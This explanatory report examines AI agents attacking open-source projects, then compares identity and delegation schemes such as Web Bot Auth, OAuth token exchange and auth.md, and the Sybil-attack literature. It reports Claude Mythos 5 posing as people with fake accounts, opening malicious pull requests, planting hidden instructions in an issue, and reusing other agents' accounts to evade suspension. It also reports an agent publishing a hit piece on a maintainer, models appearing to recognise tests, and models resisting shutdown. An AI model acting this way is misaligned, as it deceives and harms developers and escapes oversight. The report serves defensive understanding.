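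The model created several malicious repositories, and appealed after GitHub suspended one of its accounts. Suspending single accounts has limited effect against agents that can open or share others. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to co-operate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's network monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour. It told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. It also helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

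AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. On myNetwork, a volunteer happened to inspect the code and kept checking after two accounts contradicted him.

### Whether a maintainer can talk an agent out of an attack

Anthropic used replays, as it had for the PyPI upload, to test whether an agent stops once it understands that its targets are real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the record. That fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning.

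Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. A reminder therefore works best before the attack begins. The operator can give one then, but a maintainer usually can't, because they don't yet know that the agent exists.

AISI's own investigation suggests the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

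Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. But they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so AISI (2026) could not tell whether they were better behaved or had recognised the test. In fully simulated tests with its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Maintainers therefore can't assume that a newer model will be safer.

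### The controls GitHub added in 2026

In February 2026 GitHub let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*). In June it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open, then an option to let only collaborators open issues (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues*, 2026). The table lists what each control might have done against Mythos 5 if the developer had used it.

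| Control | Likely effect on the July attempt | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Turn pull requests off | Blocks the malicious pull request | No outsider can propose a change this way |
| Accept pull requests only from collaborators | Blocks the malicious pull request | Newcomers need an invitation first |
| Limit each outsider's open pull requests | None, because the model needed only one | Prolific contributors have to wait |
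| Accept issues only from collaborators | Blocks the issue with hidden instructions | Ordinary users can't report bugs there |

The limit on open pull requests addresses a different problem, an enthusiastic user whose agent opens twenty pull requests in an afternoon. Like other per-account limits, it is less effective against someone with many accounts.

A project that closes its issue tracker to outsiders also makes it harder for them to report malware, so it should publish another contact address. Restricting pull requests interferes less with reporting, because outsiders can still comment on the pull requests that collaborators open. None of the four controls would have stopped the model's emails.

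Since April, GitHub has also let maintainers see a contributor's role in the list of pull requests before opening one, and moderators can label hidden comments as low quality (GitHub, 2026). A role label would have marked Mythos 5's first account as an outsider, but it would mark most honest first-time contributors the same way.

GitHub also lets administrators archive a pull request, which closes it, locks it and removes it from public view. This is useful for junk, but archiving a malicious pull request could hide a warning like Demir's from other projects that the same accounts might approach.

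### Projects' own rules

Some projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, began requiring disclosure on every pull request in February 2026, according to a news digest from that month. Its form includes a box for people who used no generative AI. Reviewers can use an honest answer to decide what to check, and a false answer gives the project a clear reason to close the request. The requirement wouldn't have exposed Mythos 5, which was already posing as a person.

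Other projects focus more on supervision than on the tool. Matplotlib, Python's most popular plotting library, requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person has to show that they understand the change. This rule allows AI-written code but excludes agents that work unsupervised. It is hard to enforce because an agent can explain a change convincingly, so a maintainer who asks questions can't tell from the answers whether a human gave them.

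Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024, partly over copyright and quality. A ban spares maintainers from debating each case, but they still have to recognise AI-written code, and it excludes good changes as well as bad ones.

Maintainers can also list the people they trust. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch for this purpose in February 2026. A project keeps a public file of approved contributors, and an authorized person must vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. The file can also name people the project has rejected, and projects can share their lists.

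With such a list, an endorsement from an unknown second account would not have formally counted. But a patient attacker can earn a place on the list, as the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor earned a maintainer's trust. Shared lists increase this risk because one bad decision can let an attacker into several projects at once. They also make honest newcomers depend on knowing somebody.

Some projects write rules for the agents themselves. IT Brief New Zealand mentions that maintainers use agents.md files, which hold instructions for coding agents working on a repository. The instructions might be to run the tests or to leave certain tasks alone. Such a file takes little effort to write and may prevent mistakes, but only if the agent reads and follows it.

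### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib's rule led to a dispute in February 2026 with an agent called MJ Rathbun, which had submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission under the project's policy, a step he considered routine. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) on his website, The Shamblog.

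The agent argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. That position is reasonable, and some human programmers share it. But matplotlib had reserved this task for newcomers so that they could learn how to contribute. An agent that completes it in minutes takes that opportunity away, even if its code is excellent.

Shambaugh's larger concern was pressure on the people who decide what enters widely used software such as Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. A maintainer who expects a public attack after each refusal may start to accept changes to avoid one. Five months later, Mythos 5 used false endorsements to try to get code accepted, but in that case the code was malicious.

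The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the article and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between several AI models. He said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and he apologised.

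GitHub's terms make the owner of an account responsible for everything posted from it. In this case, the rule had no effect until the agent's operator chose to speak. Shambaugh points out that no AI company could have shut the agent down centrally. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers.

### How many pull requests agents make, and how many get in

In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected about 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents had opened across 61,000 repositories by mid-2025. One developer in their data submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. Maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's.

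The gap in merge rates between agent-assisted and human pull requests can be small when a developer supervises the agent. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar pull requests by people. Just over half of the merged agent-assisted requests were accepted without further changes.

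Both studies predate current models, which write better code. They also mainly describe agents working for developers who wanted the change, often in projects those developers knew. The results are therefore weak evidence of how maintainers would treat a change from an unsupervised agent that nobody on the project had invited. Acceptance rates also don't measure the time reviewers spend on changes they reject.

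The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, shows how fast that time can grow. It paid rewards for reports of security flaws from 2019 until the end of January 2026, when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the scheme after a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI. According to Stenberg, the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%. So the team went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to more than twenty.

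Ending the rewards removed a reason to submit guesses in bulk, but it also removed a reason for skilled researchers to spend time on curl. It would not discourage an agent that isn't working for money.

### Welcoming agents or refusing them

Stenberg has also benefited from AI. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. The list was useful partly because someone who understood security was responsible for it. Maintainers who welcome agents can cite results like this and the high acceptance rate for supervised pull requests. A project with many known bugs and few volunteers may gain more from such help than it loses in review time.

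Maintainers who refuse agent contributions object that an agent can produce a change in minutes, while a volunteer may need an hour to check it. IT Brief reported that maintainers had asked GitHub why they should spend time on something its sender had spent none on. Reviewing a newcomer's clumsy first attempt can be worthwhile because the newcomer may become a regular contributor. An agent whose run ends after the pull request won't retain the advice, although its operator might.

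Better models make poor quality less of a problem, but they may increase the number of agent contributions, and projects will still need someone to repair the code a year later. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change, which addresses this need more directly than a ban does and keeps most of the benefit of supervised agents. For a small project with one tired maintainer, though, checking that this person exists may take more time than the change is worth, so accepting pull requests only from known contributors is sensible.

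## Web services and agents that declare themselves: signed requests, delegation and agent registration

Matplotlib has to take a contributor's word that a person understands the change, but web services have begun to build ways for agents to prove some of what they declare. A signed request identifies the operator whose software sent it. A delegation token records which user the agent acts for and what that user allowed. A registration gives the agent its own entry in the service's records. An agent can have any of these without the others, so a valid signature from a large AI company doesn't show that any customer asked for the request.

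### Signed requests

Sites usually recognise an honest bot by its User-Agent, a line of text that names the software, or by its IP address. Anyone can copy the text, and many operators rent addresses from the same few cloud companies. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to the bot's requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, which applies RFC 9421, a general standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier works at the network company Cloudflare and Major at Google.

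1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short list of items. The list includes the name of the site it is calling, the address of the key file, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key so that it doesn't have to fetch it every time.
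4. The site applies its own policy to the key file's address. It can allow, limit or block that address, as it would an IP address.

An impostor can write OpenAI's address into a request, but the signature won't match any key that OpenAI publishes. The site therefore can't trust the address until it has checked the signature against a key published there.

The minimum signature is too weak for package uploads. It covers the site's name but not the page or the content, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A registry would do better to have agents also sign the type of request, the page address and a fingerprint of the uploaded file, so that anyone who copied the signature could only resend the same file.

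A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at a certain address signed the request, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can abandon one address and start again at another. A registry should therefore treat an unfamiliar address much like a new account.

The draft has no way to revoke a key. If a key is stolen, the operator removes it from the file, but each site keeps accepting it until its copy of the file expires. In an example by Meunier and Major, that takes up to a day. Shorter signature lifetimes limit the reuse of copied signatures, but a thief with the key can still make new ones.

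### Acting for a user

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask users whether an app may access their account. If the user agrees, the service gives the app an access token, so the app never needs the user's password. The token permits certain actions for a limited time.

Token exchange, standardised in 2020 by RFC 8693, lets software trade one token for another with narrower powers. Suppose Alice wants an agent to prepare a release of her package. The agent's platform sends the registry's login server two tokens, one representing Alice and one representing the agent, and asks for permission to stage that package. If the registry's policy allows it, the server issues a new token with contents like these:

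| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | alice | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | release-agent | Who is using it |
| Audience | The registry | Where the token works |
| Scope | Stage new versions of my-package | What the agent may do |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | When the permission ends |

Under RFC 8693, a token records delegation if it names both the user and the agent. If it names only the user, the agent can impersonate them, because the registry can't tell the two apart. When the agent passes the work to a second agent, the token can record both agents, but the registry should base its decision on the one currently acting.

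Companies fill in these fields differently. WorkOS, which sells login software, says in its *Agent Registration* documentation that the subject is the agent's registration and the actor field names the user who authorised it, which reverses the roles in RFC 8693. A registry that accepts tokens from several sources could suspend Alice when it meant to suspend her agent.

Delegation also depends on the service to enforce the limits. FusionAuth, another login company, added token exchange to its product in October 2026 and introduced the feature with a case from Australia. A man on the waiting list for a gym class had asked his AI assistant to move him to the top. The gym's booking system didn't check whose booking a member was cancelling, so the assistant cancelled the first person's booking and could not undo the change. FusionAuth offers narrower tokens as the remedy, but a token that let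 the man manage only his own bookings would have helped only if the booking system checked it.

Revocation can take time here too. A service can check a signed access token without asking the server that issued it, which is fast but doesn't reveal whether the user has since withdrawn permission. To catch withdrawals sooner, the service can ask the issuer about every request, or the issuer can make tokens last only a few minutes. For an upload that thousands of people may install, asking the issuer is worth the delay.

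### Registration made for agents

In May 2026 WorkOS released auth.md, an open protocol for agents that need to sign up for services. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which a service refuses an agent and the user has to stop work, open an account and paste a key into the chat. With auth.md, the service publishes instructions for agents in a text file on its website and can offer them several ways to register.

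| Route | Who gets the account | Whether a person must confirm | What the service or user can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider vouches for the user | The user, whom the service identifies by a verified email address or phone number | The provider asks for consent; the service doesn't | The provider tells the service to end the agent's access |
| The user claims the agent by email | The user who controls the email address | Yes, by reading a code back to the agent before it gets access | The agent's registration and its credential |
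| The agent starts anonymously | No user at first; the agent has a registration with limited permissions | Only to gain further permissions | The agent's registration and its credential |

Under the first route, the service has to rely on the provider's statement that the user agreed. In WorkOS's *auth.md*, the protocol's sample code, the agent asks the user for consent, but the service receives only the signed result.

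The email route doesn't prove that a person is involved. The service emails a link to a page that shows a six-digit code, and the user reads the code to the agent. This proves only that someone or something controls the mailbox. Claude Mythos 5 got itself a mailbox during the PyPI incident, so an email claim alone would not have ensured that a person was responsible for its account. WorkOS's hosted version also requires the user to sign in before seeing the code. That helps if the service already has reason to trust the user's account, but less if the agent opened that account too.

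WorkOS advises services whose users own the content to accept only agents that a user has claimed. A package registry fits that description.

Another proposal, IETF's *WAG* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, would let services accept any agent from an approved platform without registering each one. This is convenient for a large platform's customers, but they all lose access to a service that blocks the platform. IETF's *AAuth Bootstrap* instead ties an agent's identity to a person, who chooses a server to vouch for them. It covers agents that people run themselves under their own domain names, which suits users who don't want to go through a large company. But a server's confirmation is weak evidence of a user's identity if that user controls the server.

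### Personhood credentials and agent IDs

None of these schemes shows how many people are behind a set of accounts. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a credential that would. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. They appear under a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't combine their records about the same person. The paper suggests people could also use these credentials to show that a real person is behind an agent.

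For a registry, the main attraction is the limit of one credential per person. An operator who wanted 254 accounts, the number in the inbox.ru campaign on PyPI, would need 254 people willing to lend or sell their credentials. The limit is weaker if the registry accepts several issuers, because one person may hold a credential from each. It also doesn't stop a real person's agent from misbehaving.

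*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would be linked to information that outsiders might need, such as whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. RubyGems could have used that contact information in May 2026.

The comparison below assumes that each scheme works as designed and that nobody has stolen a key.

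| Scheme | Operator | User | Permission | Unique human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, if the site knows who controls the key's address | No | No | No |
| OAuth token exchange | Sometimes, through the actor field | Yes | Yes | No |
| auth.md, provider vouches | Yes, the agent's provider | Yes, on the provider's word | Yes | No |
| auth.md, user claims by email | No | Control of a mailbox | Yes | No |
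| auth.md, anonymous start | No | No | Only what the service allows | No |
| WAG | Yes, the approved platform | Depends on the platform | Yes | No |
| AAuth Bootstrap | Yes, the server that hosts the agent's identity | Yes, on the word of the person's server | Left to the main AAuth protocol | No |
| Personhood credential | No | No, by design | No | Yes, for each issuer |
| Agent ID, as proposed | Yes, if the ID includes a contact | Optional | No | No |

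Companies have made more progress on identifying operators and recording permission than on proving that each user is a unique human. The best-known attempt at such proof is World ID, which issues credentials after an iris scan and launched a year before Adler and colleagues published their paper.

Agent IDs have been only partly implemented. WorkOS gives each registration a number and a status, such as verified or revoked, but both apply only to one service, so other registries cannot use them. The system FusionAuth uses to recognise AI clients identifies the software, such as one vendor's assistant, but does not distinguish one user's session from another's. Neither provides the public history or emergency contact that Chan and colleagues had in mind.

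### Adoption so far

Web Bot Auth has support from large companies but is not yet a standard. According to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, and Google is experimenting with signatures for one of its agents. Amazon's cloud firewall, Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel can check signatures for the sites they serve, so many sites could use the scheme without writing any code.

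The IETF set up a working group in October 2025 and expected it to finish the specifications by the end of April 2026. The main document was still a draft when Meunier and Major updated it on 1 September. Changes between versions have caused some compatibility problems, because older software sends the key's address in a format that new software should no longer use.

The registration protocols are newer. In May 2026, WorkOS demonstrated auth.md with Cloudflare and Firecrawl, a company that collects web data for AI systems, according to WorkOS's *MCP Night 4 recap* (2026). The demonstration showed that the protocol works, but there are no figures for how many services have adopted it or how many agents have registered. PyPI, npm and RubyGems have not announced support for any of these schemes, although trusted publishing already gives them a signed statement of which workflow is uploading.

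### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over undeclared agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself and to stay away when asked.

Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025 and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In an October letter, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law.

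The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even where the customer had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

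On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA forbids a person to access a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, and that customers who use it access Amazon themselves, from their own computers, so Perplexity does not. The digital-rights group EFF had made the same argument to the court.

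Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the latest ruling, on 10 September, left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents. Its decision was narrow, covering only the early order and the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its customer terms of service.

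Amazon has since turned to contract law in an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, in which it also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Shortly before filing, it had blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and posted a notice to customers that unauthorised agents break its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claims that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords, and it declined to remove Amazon from the service.

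Contract claims could shift the risk to users. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says the ruling leaves customers' liability unclear. He thinks the law should back a site's clearly stated wishes to some extent, but worries that people would have to research whether they're allowed to visit each site.

The ruling offers little protection to a company whose own agents reach a registry they weren't sent to. Perplexity won because its customers directed the assistant. No customer is known to have directed the agents that flooded RubyGems, and OpenAI was running them itself. If an agent is only a tool, its operator is the obvious person to treat as its user. But the CFAA also requires intent, which a company could dispute if it didn't know its agents had reached a registry.

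### How services treat undeclared agents

Amazon asks agents to identify themselves and also claims the right to refuse them. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so its operator has a reason not to declare it. Rules for declared agents apply only to those whose operators choose to declare them, and operators will do so only if the service treats declared agents better than undeclared ones.

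Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a service that refused every unsigned request would turn away nearly all its human visitors. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated or evading a check. They leave each site to decide what to do with requests it can't attribute.

A registry that sets conditions only for publishing has more options than a shop. It could give new accounts a low upload limit and raise it for agents with a known operator. Operators would then have a reason to declare their agents, and an honest newcomer who publishes one package a week would not notice the limit.

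Such a limit would not have stopped the RubyGems flood by itself. With a cap of five packages a day for each undeclared account, the agents would have needed about 200 accounts to send 2,000 packages in two days, and they were able to open many accounts. Rewarding agents for declaring themselves works only if undeclared accounts are hard to open in large numbers, so a registry still needs good sign-up checks and ways to recognise undeclared agents.

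Signatures could have helped more with finding the operator. If OpenAI's network had signed everything its agents sent, RubyGems could have contacted the company on the first day of the flood. Operators can do this without relying on the agent by routing all outgoing traffic through a gateway that adds the signature. OpenAI's practice with Operator shows that a company may sign one product's requests and still have other agents that outsiders can't identify.

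Even a gateway would have missed part of what happened. The London councils' sites received only requests from RubyDoc.info's servers, which would not have carried OpenAI's signature. In the PyPI case, Anthropic thought the test had no internet connection, so it had no reason to sign the traffic. Criminals won't sign their requests, or will sign them from a throwaway domain, so signing is most useful when a co-operative operator makes a mistake somewhere other than in its network controls.

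### Gatekeepers and privacy

Critics of these schemes fear that a few large companies will decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare helped write the Web Bot Auth draft and also checks signatures for the sites it protects. If those sites accept its default list of trusted agents, a newcomer in practice needs Cloudflare's approval. WAG and FusionAuth also rely on lists of approved platforms or domains. WorkOS advertises this role to AI companies, saying that its protocol makes a provider "the identity broker for every service a user's agent touches".

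Defenders can reply that the protocols are open. Anyone with a website can publish a key, a site can check signatures without an intermediary, and any agent can use auth.md's email route. This answers the objection only for sites that judge operators themselves. A small registry without the staff to do so will probably copy someone else's list, so it matters whether that list has published criteria and a way to appeal.

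Signatures also make agents easier to track, because every site sees the same key address. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, never an individual. A large provider can do that easily, and its customers are then hard to tell apart. Someone who runs a single agent from a personal domain can't, because the address points to them on every site the agent visits. Individuals who want privacy therefore have a reason to use a large provider's agent, which adds to the gatekeepers' power.

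A provider that vouches for users learns which services they register with, because it has to issue a separate statement for each service. In many cases the provider runs the agent and would know anyway. People who run their own agents lose more privacy, but they can use the email route instead.

To stop an agent, a registry needs somebody who can act on a complaint within hours, but it doesn't need the user's name. It can accept a provider's signature for that purpose while the provider keeps the user's details. This is safer for a pseudonymous developer than giving the registry a phone number, as long as the provider doesn't disclose those details without good reason.

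## Whether agents should hold lasting accounts of their own

A registry can have somebody to contact about an agent without giving the agent an account. Whether to give it one matters because the agent may finish its task in an afternoon, while the account stays open until somebody closes it.

### Four options

Suppose Alice maintains a package and wants an agent to release new versions of it. If the agent has no account, it works inside Alice's login session, and the registry records the agent's releases as hers.

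Alice could instead get the agent a temporary credential for one task, such as staging version 2.1. It expires when the task ends or after a fixed time. Trusted publishing and delegation tokens both work roughly like this.

A machine account with a named sponsor belongs to the agent and stays open between tasks. The sponsor agrees to take responsibility for the account and can close it. GitHub's terms require this kind of arrangement.

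Finally, an agent can open an account itself and have sole control of the password and recovery address. The agent may have an operator, but the registry has no way to contact them. Claude Mythos 5 had an account like this on PyPI.

| Option | Attribution | Revocation | Reputation | Liability | Damage if the agent goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | Everything looks like the user's work | The user ends the session | The agent's conduct goes on the user's record | The user is the obvious target | Anything the user can do |
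| Temporary credential | To the user, and to the agent if the credential names it | Automatic on expiry | None, unless the service links one task to the next | Whoever authorised the task | One task's permissions, until expiry |
| Machine account with a sponsor | To the account and its sponsor | The sponsor or the service closes it | The account's own | The sponsor | Anything the account can do, while it stays open |
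| Account that answers to no one | To the account only | Only the service can close it, and the agent may open another | The account's own, which the agent can abandon | Nobody the service can name | The same, with nobody to stop the agent itself |

### What a separate account adds

When an agent uses Alice's login, a bad release it publishes looks like her work, and she may struggle to prove otherwise. A dishonest user can also blame an agent for something she did herself. A separate account makes both problems less likely, and it can have narrower permissions. If Alice maintains 40 packages, her login gives the agent access to all of them, while a separate account might give it access to only one.

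A temporary credential offers the same two advantages if it names the agent, but a lasting account also builds a record of the agent's past releases. A registry might reasonably raise an agent's upload limit after 200 clean releases, but it can't do so if the agent appears under a new name each time.

An account's record is useful only if it describes the agent that will act next, but an agent can get a new model, new instructions and new memories while its account stays the same. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, switched between several AI models. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares the general problem to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. A registry could ask sponsors to report changes to an agent and then treat its account as partly new, but it would have to trust them to report honestly.

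The first objection to lasting accounts is that if nobody is responsible for an account, a registry can close it but can't penalise anyone or make anyone change their behaviour. Agents can also easily create many accounts, as the RubyGems flood showed.

Access can also remain after the task ends. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents reused an earlier agent's GitHub accounts. The risk is milder for sponsored accounts, but a sponsor can still change jobs or forget that the account exists.

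A registry could keep an agent's record without giving the agent lasting access. It would give the agent a permanent identifier that can't be used to publish, and Alice would issue a temporary credential under that identifier for each release. An expired credential would be useless to anyone who found it, and the registry could still count the 200 clean releases. But somebody would have to authorise every task. If Alice automated this step, the system that issues the credentials would have lasting access instead.

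### Why one party can pass as many

Records and sanctions work better if a registry can tell when two accounts belong to the same party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is in peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central operator. These systems often guard against a dishonest computer by giving the same job to several, but this fails if one party controls them all.

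A participant in such a system can check that two strangers are different parties by asking a trusted authority, testing the strangers itself, or relying on participants it has already accepted. Douceur proved limits on the last two methods.

A direct test has to require something that one party can't easily supply twice, such as the answer to a computing puzzle within an hour. Someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least ρ participants. If a registry set a puzzle that took an old laptop the full hour, a company with the computing power of 10,000 such laptops could open 10,000 accounts in that time.

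The registry would also have to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an applicant could solve one puzzle, open an account and start on the next, so even the old laptop could open 24 accounts a day.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs five existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who controls five accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with the resources for only one identity can also approach separate groups of five, presenting a new identity to each, and could obtain 20 identities among 100 honest members. Open-source projects that share lists of trusted contributors face a similar problem if they don't check who is behind each name.

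A cryptographic key can show that the same party has returned, but not that two keys belong to different parties. Keys alone therefore don't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely. The authority must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* offers no method for doing so.

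Douceur also warned that designers can overlook their system's dependence on an outside authority. PyPI's reliance on email providers is an example.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

A registry that can't tell how many parties are behind its accounts can still give account holders a reason to keep a good record. Friedman and Resnick worked out what is lost by doing this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; published in a journal in 2001). In their model, many players are paired at random each round, and each player either cooperates or defects. The table shows one player's points.

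| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| This player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| This player defects | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive, so players stay for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

Suppose nobody can change names, and players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next round, if still in the game, that player gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The chance of still being in the game is 1 − α, so cooperation pays if

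1 ≤ 2(1 − α)

This holds when α is at most 1/2, which means that players stay for at least two rounds on average.

If new names are free, a defector can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Established players then have to treat all newcomers worse, which Friedman and Resnick call making them pay their dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, while the established player defects with probability q.

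In a large population where mistakes are rare, an established player can expect q(2 − α) more points in a round than a newcomer. A player who defects and returns under a new name loses this advantage for one round, so cooperation pays if

1 ≤ (1 − α) × q(2 − α)

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the condition becomes 1 ≤ 0.9 × 1.9 × q, so q must be at least 0.585. Established players therefore have to exploit newcomers in about 59% of their meetings with them. A newcomer can expect −0.05 points in the first round, while an established player can expect 1.06. This exploitation reduces the group's total points by about 5% compared with full cooperation.

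These dues also fall on honest newcomers. Imposing dues only after a round in which somebody defected would rarely spare them, because in a large population somebody defects by mistake or out of malice in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues.

On a registry, dues could be low upload limits or a waiting period for new accounts. Dues give account holders a reason to behave well only if they expect to stay. In the formula, when α exceeds about 0.38, meaning players stay for fewer than 2.6 rounds on average, even exploiting every newcomer isn't enough to deter defection.

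An agent that opens an account for one task and never returns is unaffected by how the account is treated later. A waiting period that outlasts the agent's session can still be an obstacle, but it gives the agent no incentive to behave well.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for each name. In their example, a given fee lowers a rich player's payoff by only a hundredth as much as a poor player's. With α at 0.1, a fee has to take about 1.1 points from a rich player to deter defection. The same fee would take about 111 points from a poor player, far more than the 10 points a typical stay is worth, so poor players would never join. A registry fee high enough to matter to an AI company would likewise exclude students.

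Their preferred solution was a trusted issuer that gives each person one pseudonym per community, for life, without revealing who holds it. Nobody could shed a bad record and return as a trusted member, so communities would not need to treat newcomers worse until they had earned trust. Personhood credentials use much the same idea. Both schemes need an authority that can check whether an applicant already has a pseudonym or credential, a problem Douceur left unsolved.

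### Copies that share dispositions but not records

An issuer can give each person one identity because people are fairly easy to count. Agents are harder to count because an operator can start 1,000 copies of one model, and each copy can open an account. The copies tend to act in similar ways, but each account starts with an empty record.

Copies of the same agent share dispositions, so each copy's record is evidence about the others. If one copy uploads malware, a registry has reason to suspect every copy with the same instructions, including those with clean records. A registry also knows more about how a new account run by a well-tested agent will behave than about how a new human user will.

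This reasoning works only if the registry knows which model is behind each account and what that model has been told to do. Even then, circumstances matter a lot, as Anthropic's replays of the myNetwork incident showed.

Endorsements of a package from ten copies of a model also give a maintainer little more evidence than one endorsement would, because the copies are likely to miss the same problems.

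Sanctions raise a different problem, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with twins named Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin cares only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. A punishment therefore has to reach everyone who shares the goal.

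It's unclear which kind of twins AI copies resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. These models resisted more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the models were much older than today's, and resisting shutdown is very different from caring about another copy's account.

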